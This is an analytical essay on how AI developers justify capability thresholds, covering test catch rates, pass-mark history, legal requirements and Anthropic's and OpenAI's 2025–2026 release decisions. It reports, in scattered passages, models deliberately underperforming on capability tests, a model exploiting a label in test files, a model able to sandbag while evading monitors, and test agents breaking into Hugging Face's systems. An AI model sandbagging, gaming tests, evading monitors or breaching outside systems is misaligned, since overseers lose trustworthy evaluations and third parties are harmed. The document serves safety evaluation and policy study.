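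The catch rate is also less simple than the example suggests, because models aren't just dangerous or harmless. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model danger as a level on a single scale and assume that tests can only reveal levels the model has reached. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere beyond the threshold, the chance that they have detected a crossing is

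1 − e^(−k × d),

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and k is how sensitive the tests are. The chance is zero at the threshold itself. A model has to go nearly twice as far past it for a 90 percent chance of detection as for a 69 percent chance. If developers measure the catch rate on a model that is far over the line, they will overestimate how often their test catches one that has only just crossed. Bova and colleagues recommend spreading investment between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, which limits how late the detection can be.

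A model that underperforms on purpose is a worse problem, because it lowers the catch rate in a way the score doesn't reveal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in some experiments scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Suppose the developer's validation found a catch rate of 90 percent, but 30 percent of dangerous models hide their abilities and always pass. The real catch rate is 63 percent. A cleared model then has about a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous, and following the test leads to a greater expected loss than ignoring it.

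Kaur's method for measuring a catch rate is to run the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Reporting this would be an easy improvement, but the measured rate will be too high if the reference model doesn't hide its abilities and the new one does. In the example, with a measured rate of 90 percent, the developer can still trust a clean result if it has good reason to believe that fewer than about 23 percent of dangerous models would successfully hide their abilities. That reason must come from evidence outside the test.

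## Can the exact place of a line be arbitrary and the line still be justified?

A developer that calculates its threshold from costs and probabilities still has to guess most of the inputs, so a critic can call the result arbitrary. How serious this charge is depends on what the critic means by "arbitrary". Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* traces the word to the Latin for a judge. In English it first described decisions, such as punishments, that the law left to a judge's discretion, but people now also use it for anything settled by chance or whim.

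Suppose the law allows two to five years in prison for a burglary. If a judge weighs the case, chooses three years and explains why, the sentence is arbitrary in the older sense, because three and a half years might have been just as defensible. If the judge rolls a die instead, the sentence is arbitrary in the newer sense, even if it is also three years. A capability threshold can be arbitrary in the older sense and still be justified, but its defenders have to show that a defensible range exists and that the threshold lies within it.

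### The argument over pass marks

In the 1970s, American schools and states were adopting tests with pass marks for "mastery" or "minimal competence". Gene Glass examined the methods for setting these marks in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) and concluded that every one either was blatantly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. He published the argument as a journal article in 1978, and it started a short, intense debate.

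Glass cited a study in which the same eight judges used two established methods to set a pass mark for a 180-question professional exam. Both methods ask judges to imagine a barely competent candidate. In the first, they mark the wrong answers this person could rule out, and in the second, they estimate how many questions of each kind the person would get right. The first method produced a pass mark of 46 percent and the second 69 percent. Assuming a typical spread of scores, Glass estimated that 63 percent of candidates would pass under the first and 7 percent under the second.

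A percentage score also means little unless we know how hard the questions are. Two items on a reading test assessed the same narrow skill, but 56 percent of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "firm" and 88 percent could pick out "girl". Requiring 8 correct answers out of 10 would be strict for items like the first and lenient for items like the second. AI developers have the same problem whenever they replace a question set, because a cut score of 60 percent may be much harder or easier to reach on the new questions.

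Glass also considered setting the pass mark by weighing how bad each kind of error is, which is essentially the method that gave a 2 percent line for AI safeguards. He objected that someone still has to decide how much worse it is to pass a student who will drop out of college than to fail one who would have graduated. He was right, but a stated judgment about the errors is easier to argue about than a pass mark alone. The only case he found persuasive was one where later success rises with test scores up to a point and then abruptly levels off, because teaching pupils past that point would achieve nothing. He thought such an abrupt change was unlikely.

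Glass didn't think people should refuse to make arbitrary decisions, and wrote that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman". But he rejected the view that any standard is better than none. In 1975, a Florida school district that had defined "mentally retarded" as an IQ below 75 switched to a definition that combined several cut-offs. So few pupils met the new definition that regular classrooms filled with children whose teachers had no training or materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district restored the old definition. Glass would have changed the proportion of pupils in special classes slightly and watched what happened. More generally, he wanted schools to judge whether results were rising or falling, though he conceded that someone would still have to decide how large a fall required action.

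Glass had criticised James Popham's work on pass marks, and Popham replied in 1978 that setting them requires judgment but need not be capricious. Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* says this became the most widely adopted rebuttal. In another work from that year, quoted in Hunter's *Defining Educational Standards and Determining Their Reasonableness*, Popham described serious standard-setting as people bringing "their best analytic powers to bear on important decisions". For him, this meant using decent data, consulting widely and trying systematically to make sense of the results.

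Shepard agrees that standards can be set carefully but denies that this refutes Glass. People just above and just below a pass mark are virtually indistinguishable, however carefully a committee chose the mark. She also thinks flawed standards are better than none only if someone would have to make pass-fail decisions anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm from misclassification. AI developers have to decide whether to release each model and with what safeguards, so the main question for them is whether the benefits are large enough.

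### What test-makers learned

Neither side won the theoretical argument. Cizek (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores*, first published in 1996, reports that a growing number of specialists stopped thinking of a pass mark as a right answer to be discovered. Drawing on the legal idea of due process, Cizek defines setting a pass mark as following a rational set of procedures that produces a number. The American professional standards of 1985 called for test-makers to explain the rationale for a cut score, the method used to set it and the qualifications of the people who took part.

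In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe a process in which a panel of perhaps 10 to 15 qualified judges recommends a provisional score. Policymakers then set the final score, because it takes a value judgment to decide whether passing someone who should fail is worse than failing someone who should pass. Staff document the process so that someone could later reconstruct and defend it, and they check whether the results are reasonable after the first round of testing. Zieky and Perie add that if one of the two errors does no harm, nobody needs a cut score. Karnofsky's criteria for AI thresholds follow the same logic, since a developer whose safeguards had no drawbacks could use them on every model and would not need a threshold.

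An AI developer could copy much of this at little expense. For example, it could ask an outside panel to recommend a cut score, then publish how much the members disagreed.

Michael Kane, in a chapter of Blömeke and Gustafsson's *Standard Setting in Education* (2017), argues that a good procedure can't justify a standard by itself, though a bad one can discredit it. In high-stakes cases he also wants evidence about outcomes, which can set bounds on where the line goes. The line has to be strict enough to achieve its purpose but not so strict that it causes serious side effects. People still have to choose a point between the bounds, but that choice is less arbitrary when the bounds are close together.

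Kane gives the example of June 17, 1998, when almost 30 million Americans became clinically overweight because the National Institutes of Health had changed the body mass index cut-offs. The exact cut-offs were a little arbitrary, but extensive research on heart disease and diabetes supported their general location. Side effects can also limit how high a line should be set. Hunter reports that when Quebec raised the pass mark on its provincial exams from 50 to 60 percent in the 1980s, one of the main effects was that more students dropped out of school.

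### The drink-driving limit

In England, a driver may have up to 80 milligrams of alcohol in every 100 millilitres of blood. In Scotland the limit is 50, so a driver with a reading of 70 commits an offence by driving across the border from England. Nothing special happens in the body at either limit, and legislators could have chosen 55 or 75.

They did have evidence when they chose, though. In American units, the two limits are 0.05 and 0.08 percent. Blomberg, Peck and colleagues studied crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. They compared drivers who had crashed with others on the road at the same places and times, and estimated how much alcohol raised the risk of a crash after adjusting for other differences between the drivers.

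| Blood alcohol (percent) | Crash risk compared with a sober driver |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.06 times |
| 0.05 | 1.38 times |
| 0.08 | 2.69 times |
| 0.10 | 4.79 times |
| 0.15 | 22.1 times |

This curve rules out most limits, even though it has no flat section or sudden corner of the kind that would have satisfied Glass. A limit far below 0.03 percent would punish people who are barely more dangerous than sober drivers, and a limit of 0.15 percent would allow people to drive at about 20 times the normal risk. Between these, legislators have to weigh deaths and injuries against people's freedom to have a drink and drive home. Scotland and England can reasonably disagree about that, and either country's limit is much easier to defend than 0.001 or 0.3 percent.

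A comparable curve for an AI weapons threshold would show how much harm models cause at different test scores. Attacks are too rare to draw that curve, so the nearest substitute would show how much models with different scores help novices with a harmless laboratory task. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides roughly one very uncertain point on this substitute curve.

Suppose researchers ran four good trials and found that models scoring 40, 55, 70 and 85 percent on a question set raised novices' success rates on a harmless task by 0, 1, 8 and 25 percentage points. A developer could then defend a cut score of 60 or 65, and arguing over the choice would be much like arguing over the Scottish and English limits. A cut score of 84 would be hard to defend, because models just below it would already help novices a great deal. The developer would still need evidence that success on the harmless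 task predicts success with a weapon.

No developer appears to have published a curve like this for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are more promising because they are common enough to count, though investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any. Until such curves exist, a developer can't defend its cut score by comparing it to a drink-driving limit, because data support the range from which that limit was chosen, while the range for an AI cut score is mostly unknown.

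### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the legislature sets the limit in advance and a court only has to find out how fast the driver went. A ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard, because the court also has to decide afterwards what counts as excessive.

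Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply, because people have to predict how a court will rule, and the court has to decide each case individually. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Police test huge numbers of drivers, so it makes sense to set the alcohol limit once. Developers release only a handful of leading models a year, and these differ in important ways, which favours a standard.

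The companies' weapons thresholds are standards in this sense, since words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave most of the decision until after the tests. But an independent court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive, while an AI developer usually decides whether its own model's help is significant, often when a release depends on the answer. A standard is much less appealing when the party it constrains also interprets it. Courts also tend to rule after the harm has happened, which would be too late for a pandemic.

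Developers could combine a fixed line with case-by-case judgment, as British drink-driving law does. Driving above the alcohol limit is one offence, and driving while unfit through drink is another, which doesn't require any particular reading. A developer could promise to apply safeguards whenever a model reaches the cut score, and also whenever other evidence suggests that a lower-scoring model is dangerous. This would limit the company's discretion to call a high-scoring model safe, without letting it use a low score as a reason to ignore warning signs.

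### Why rivals might want a visible line

A precise line can also help people coordinate, largely regardless of where it is. Driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, but everyone in a country has to use the same side. Similarly, rival AI developers might each be willing to hold back a dangerous model if they could trust the others to do so, and a clear threshold makes it easier to tell whether the others have done so.

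Suppose two developers each have a model that may be dangerous. Each would gain 3 units if both held back and 1 if both released. If only one released, it would gain 2 and its rival nothing. Let q be a developer's estimate of the chance that its rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 3q on average, and releasing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. The developer does better by holding back if

3q > q + 1,

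which means that q must be above one half. If both have promised only to hold back models that give "significant" help, each may suspect the other of reading the word generously, and q could easily fall below a half. If both have promised to hold back any model that scores above 60 on a test run by an outsider, each can check what the other did, and both have more reason for trust. The promise would work about as well with a cut score of 65.

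A clear line would not be enough if releasing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, because each developer would then do better by releasing no matter what its rival did. A regulator would have to penalise developers for breaking the promise, though a clear line would help the regulator too. Livingston and Zieky, whom Hunter quotes, make the related point that people can't set an exam's pass mark objectively but can apply it objectively to everyone.

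Published frameworks mostly lack this advantage. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether companies had kept them. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Several also judge their risk relative to competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together without anyone departing from the norm. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit on risk would at least reveal when a company weakened its standards.

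The need to coordinate can justify choosing 60 over 65 when both are defensible, or choosing some number over none, but it can't justify measuring the wrong thing, because the coordination argument applies whether or not the test measures danger. Two developers could coordinate perfectly on a test of general science knowledge, and still hold back harmless models that do well on it and release dangerous ones that do badly. Exact quantities such as training compute or log-perplexity are attractive partly because they are easy to state and check, but a threshold can be easy to enforce and still do little for safety.

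Coordination is also a reason not to move a threshold often, because rivals and regulators need it to stay fixed long enough to rely on it. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to revise thresholds as evidence arrives. A sensible compromise is to revise them on a schedule and publish the reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a developer is correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment.

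### What the law requires

Legislators in California, New York and the EU have required or encouraged developers to have thresholds, but none has decided where a capability threshold should be.

| Law or code | Who sets the threshold | Fixed cut score? | What the developer must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No | To the public: how it approaches defining and assessing thresholds, and why it makes any material change to its framework |
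| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | No | Much the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer that signs | No | To the EU's AI Office: how its risk tiers keep risk acceptable |

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk involves an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature set those numbers but left developers to decide what level of capability creates such a risk and which test result would reveal it.

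Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The law has no equivalent requirement for a developer to justify where it first set its thresholds. A developer that starts with a lax threshold and keeps it may therefore have to explain less than one that starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it slightly.

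Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature originally passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition was a standard in Kaplow's sense. The agreed version relies instead on developers' own published frameworks.

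The EU Code requires more of developers who choose to sign it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories generally base their risk tiers on capabilities. They have to justify how these tiers keep each risk acceptable, and they have to add a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. However, they submit the justification to the AI Office and have to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Rivals and independent researchers may therefore never see the reasoning, which makes the Code less useful for coordination.

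All three arrangements leave the decision mainly to developers, which most experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues did not want. But those experts reached no consensus on how to justify a threshold, so legislators had no accepted method to write into law.

Having developers write their own thresholds also gives them an incentive to be vague. Under SB 53, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises safeguards at a score of 60, California's attorney general can easily check whether it kept that promise. A company that promises them for "significant" help faces less legal risk because it can argue that the help wasn't significant. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish a measurable trigger and the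 reasons for choosing it, much as test-makers already do for a pass mark.

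## What the tests could show when models neared the thresholds

When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had measurable triggers of roughly this kind. It had set cut scores for most of its biological weapons tests, and it published many of the results. Between then and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whether their models had reached thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. These decisions are the best available evidence of how much unvalidated tests can contribute to a release decision.

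### Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needed the third level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company measured this help against the tools available in 2023. A footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) instead describes the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. A model that could help someone obtain a weapon but not deploy it would reach the threshold under the footnote's "or", but perhaps not under the earlier "and".

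The policy required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that reached the threshold, and to any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it.

The most direct test was an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in the system card, its published report on the model's testing. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps. Anthropic had decided that risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied the average grade by 2.8 or less, and that the model would pose significant additional risk if it multiplied the grade by at least 5 or raised it by at least 80 percentage points.

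The internet group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which is 2.53 times as high. This was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit of that range to rule the capability out.

That was a reasonable way to read such a small trial. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the margins reflect uncertainty about the averages, the internet group's true average could have been as low as 12 percent or as high as 38. Opus 4's 63 percent would be about 5.3 times the lower figure and 1.7 times the higher one. The trial couldn't reliably distinguish a model below the lower cut score from one above the upper cut score.

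If 100 percent was the highest possible grade, no model could have reached the upper cut score in this trial. The internet group scored 25 percent, and Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, point out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent. Adding 80 points to 25 percent gives 105 percent. Both figures would make sense if the internet group had scored 20 percent, because going from 20 to 100 is a fivefold increase and a gain of 80 points. Anthropic may have had such a baseline in mind, but it attributes the numbers only to its "threat analysis".

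The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Cut score | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First multi-step virology task | Below 50 percent rules the capability out, above 80 percent rules it in | 83 percent |
| Second multi-step virology task | Same | 72 percent |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 22.1 percent, the experts' average | Above the cut score, as were earlier models |
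| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Evading the safety screening of DNA orders | Complete success for at least one pathogen | No complete success |

Two earlier Claude models had done slightly better on the weapons questions, scoring 18 of 33, and Anthropic considered the human grading on that test unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic published no formula for combining these results, so the conclusion was a judgment based on all of them.

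After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next frontier model the stricter safeguards even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It says it wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them, and wanted to start finding and fixing their faults. The decision depended mainly on the expectation that the next model would be more capable, much as the developer in the earlier worked example applied safeguards because of its starting probability.

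The unvalidated tests mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, because Anthropic relied on them to leave off ASL-3 safeguards. The results were not conclusive. Sonnet 4 multiplied the average grade in the uplift trial by only 1.70, but participants had used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one. On the two virology tasks it scored 55 and about 64 percent, in the middle zone where Anthropic had said a model would need additional evaluation. The specialists did find Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4, and the decision may well have been right.

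For Opus 4, the new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic expected the classifiers to use a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes to block legitimate requests. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

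Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight developers and judged this activation "largely justified". They thought the tests gave too little evidence to tell whether models could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon, but that the danger was plausible enough to act on.

Much less was known about other companies' models. Ho and Berg could find nothing published about biological tests by four of the eight developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 in general, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

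### What happened in a real laboratory

A good written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. Anthropic said in the system card that it didn't know how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of hands-on skills. It later said it had supported a wet-lab trial. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

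That trial is also the closest thing to a check on the May 2025 decision, because Opus 4 was among the models participants could use. They could also use leading models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all with safety classifiers turned off.

Knowledge tests had suggested that such models would help a great deal. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors. Hong and colleagues had planned for AI to more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, from 18.8 percent in the internet group to 40.4 percent in the AI group. In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters,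 people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report that the survey forecasts also had the share more than doubling, from 12 percent in the internet group to 27 percent in the AI group.

The actual completion rates were 6.6 percent with only the internet and 5.2 percent with AI, so the AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

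More detailed measures favoured AI. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI probably helped novices get further without helping many more of them to finish.

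Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between results on the knowledge tests and in the laboratory. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture, which suggests that more use alone would not have closed the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

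Novices benefited much more when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The study was small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Still, the contrast suggests that question sets are a better guide to how much AI helps with biology on a computer than to how much it helps in a laboratory.

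Anthropic's lower cut score of 2.8 applied to grades for written plans, whereas the laboratory figure compares success rates, so the two are not directly comparable. If the cut score were applied to the laboratory results anyway, it would clear the models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, and Anthropic could have considered removing the safeguards. The confidence interval ends at 2.62, and the range from the later analysis that pooled all the tasks also ends just under 2.8. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. Anthropic describes the evidence from such studies as ambiguous.

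The results couldn't settle much about current models by the time they appeared. GPT-5 became available to participants on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The trial could help clear less capable models, but not the stronger ones Anthropic now had to make decisions about.

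Ho and Berg suggest running studies like this at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. The delay would remain, but several trials would show whether the effect on novices was growing as test scores rose. That trend would be more useful to a developer than one precise answer about an old model.

### OpenAI's precautionary classification in biology

OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025 it announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, which it described as the ability to give meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training". It acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and said it would not wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which it says was the first model it treated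 as High in biology.

The question was still open fourteen months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra sometimes refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Cut score | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
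| Virology troubleshooting | 31 percent | 56 percent | 63 percent |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 percent | 41 percent | 45 percent |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80 percent | 63 percent | 90 percent |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36 percent | 48 percent | 63 percent |

Astra exceeded the cut scores for three of the four tests on the upper bound. OpenAI thought two of those three tests might have become saturated and was considering retiring them. It decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, but thought wet-lab studies might eventually change that decision.

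One of the three results depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. On the multiple-choice test, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined to answer 16 fully. If it knew the answers to half of those 16, its real score would be 77 percent, just below the cut score. OpenAI's method is suitably cautious, but it means that training a model to refuse can affect whether the test gives a clear result.

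Anthropic and OpenAI set different cut scores for the same virology questions. Anthropic chose 22.1 percent, the average score of human experts. OpenAI chose 31 percent, about the level that only a fifth of the experts exceeded. A model that scored 25 percent would have been over Anthropic's line and under OpenAI's, though Astra scored so far above both that the choice no longer mattered. OpenAI tests these skills because it thinks learning laboratory work is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Neither company shows that a novice's chance of making a weapon changes much at either score.

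OpenAI's cut scores for its higher biological level, Critical, have even less support. That level includes models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI introduced three new tests for it with Astra and wrote that it was difficult to set a cut score for each. It based the cut scores partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after noticing that some versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out how many correct answers each question had. Astra scored below all the cut scores for this level, which OpenAI took as grounds for not applying the strictest safeguards.

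### OpenAI's finding on cyberattacks

In the cyber decision, by contrast, OpenAI reached a definite conclusion. A model can reach the Critical level either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to receive that rating.

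A standard test was not enough to establish this. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't use the flaw it had received, so it recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a test from flaws made public after the model's training data ended. On that test, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

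OpenAI's experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

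These experiments are much better evidence than OpenAI has for biology. The threshold describes breaking into well-defended software, and testers can safely let a model attempt this on an isolated copy, so they don't have to infer the ability from answers to questions. Such a test comes close to Karnofsky's limit eval.

The evidence still did not fully match the threshold's wording, which refers to "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI describes successful attacks on two such systems in its own expert-led tests. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A sceptic could argue that OpenAI applied the Critical label slightly early. If so, OpenAI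 erred on the side of caution, and the experiments still showed a serious capability.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It encrypted the model's saved versions, added monitors that could alert staff to stop the model's work, and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first announcement, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

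The evidence that Astra was dangerous doesn't establish that these safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's leadership decided that they were, based on an internal safety group's advice and a report that the company published only in summary.

The threshold was also not the only reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's added urgency to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the damage came from models that the strictest threshold did not cover.

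### Judging whether a model can do AI research

Developers also have thresholds for models that could automate AI research. The worry is that such a model could speed up the development of more capable models, faster than people can make them safe. A developer's own staff do AI research every day, so the company has plenty of realistic tasks to use as tests. Yet by early 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped relying on its tests for this threshold.

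In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. The model had saturated most of the tests that might have supported this claim. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

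The staff who answer a survey like this know what the job involves, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test, and they may have worked with the model on real projects. Their answers could therefore have better content validity than a set of programming puzzles.

Staff surveys are much harder for outsiders to check than question sets. Another evaluator can run a question set again, but can't easily repeat a survey whose respondents need to know both the model and how one company works internally. The staff also work for a business that wants to release the model, and they may misjudge its abilities in the same way. The sample was small too. Even if all 16 respondents had been chosen at random and had said that the model couldn't do the job, up to about 17 percent of similar staff might have disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but wouldn't correct a misjudgment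 that everyone shared.

METR could compare Anthropic's conclusion with other evidence, including early results from a programming test, its own time horizon estimates for several Claude models and impressions from the model's public use. Outsiders can follow the trend in time horizons without trusting a company's staff, and a sudden jump would be a reason to look more closely. But nobody has established which time horizon corresponds to an entry-level researcher, so the trend can't show whether a model has reached the threshold.

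In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but that the system for making such decisions had "broken down". He still considered every other company's system worse.

OpenAI kept using tests but replaced those that no longer worked. One older test was becoming saturated, and another contained problems that a model could not solve under the test conditions. One of the replacements consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78 percent), which OpenAI reports was below its cut score. OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

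This test is closer to the real job than most, and OpenAI knows the correct answers. But other researchers can't easily repeat a test built on private experiments, and only nine unsolved bugs are left to distinguish Astra from better models. A low score is also less reassuring than it used to be, because Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI didn't report that Astra had done this on the research tests. The possibility matters more for those tests than it did for cyberattacks, because a model can fail to fix a bug on purpose but can't break into a browser by underperforming.

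### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high, either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and said that capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected when it set them.

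On one reading of this record, the thresholds pushed companies to prepare safeguards. Anthropic had its classifiers ready when it released Opus 4, with a burden it considers reasonable, and some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. OpenAI treated its models as High without waiting to confirm that they had reached that threshold.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards arrived in time. The laboratory trial gives little reason to think that Opus 4 without safeguards would have enabled many novices to make a weapon, although it can't exclude a substantial effect. A safer conclusion is that Anthropic had the safeguards in place before anyone had shown they were needed. For a risk this severe, that is a success if the danger was plausible enough and the burden on legitimate users was modest.

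Anthropic itself gives a less favourable reading. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use the evidence it had gathered to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its uncertainty left it with what it calls a "weak external case". A company can tell its staff to apply safeguards because it isn't sure that a model is safe. But it will have more trouble persuading a competitor to adopt the same safeguards, or a government to require them, when its best trial showed no significant difference between novices with AI and those without.

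Better tests might not have changed this. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation, and there is no way to tell how governments would have responded to clearer results. Two outsiders, Ho and Berg, did accept the case for precaution, though not the stronger claim that the model was dangerous.

Both readings are partly right, because the companies wanted thresholds to serve two purposes that require different amounts of evidence. "We cannot rule it out" was enough for a company to adopt safeguards it could afford, but not enough to persuade others to take costly action. The Astra finding shows that better evidence is possible when testers can safely observe the dangerous act, so the zone of ambiguity is a bigger problem for biology than for cyberattacks.

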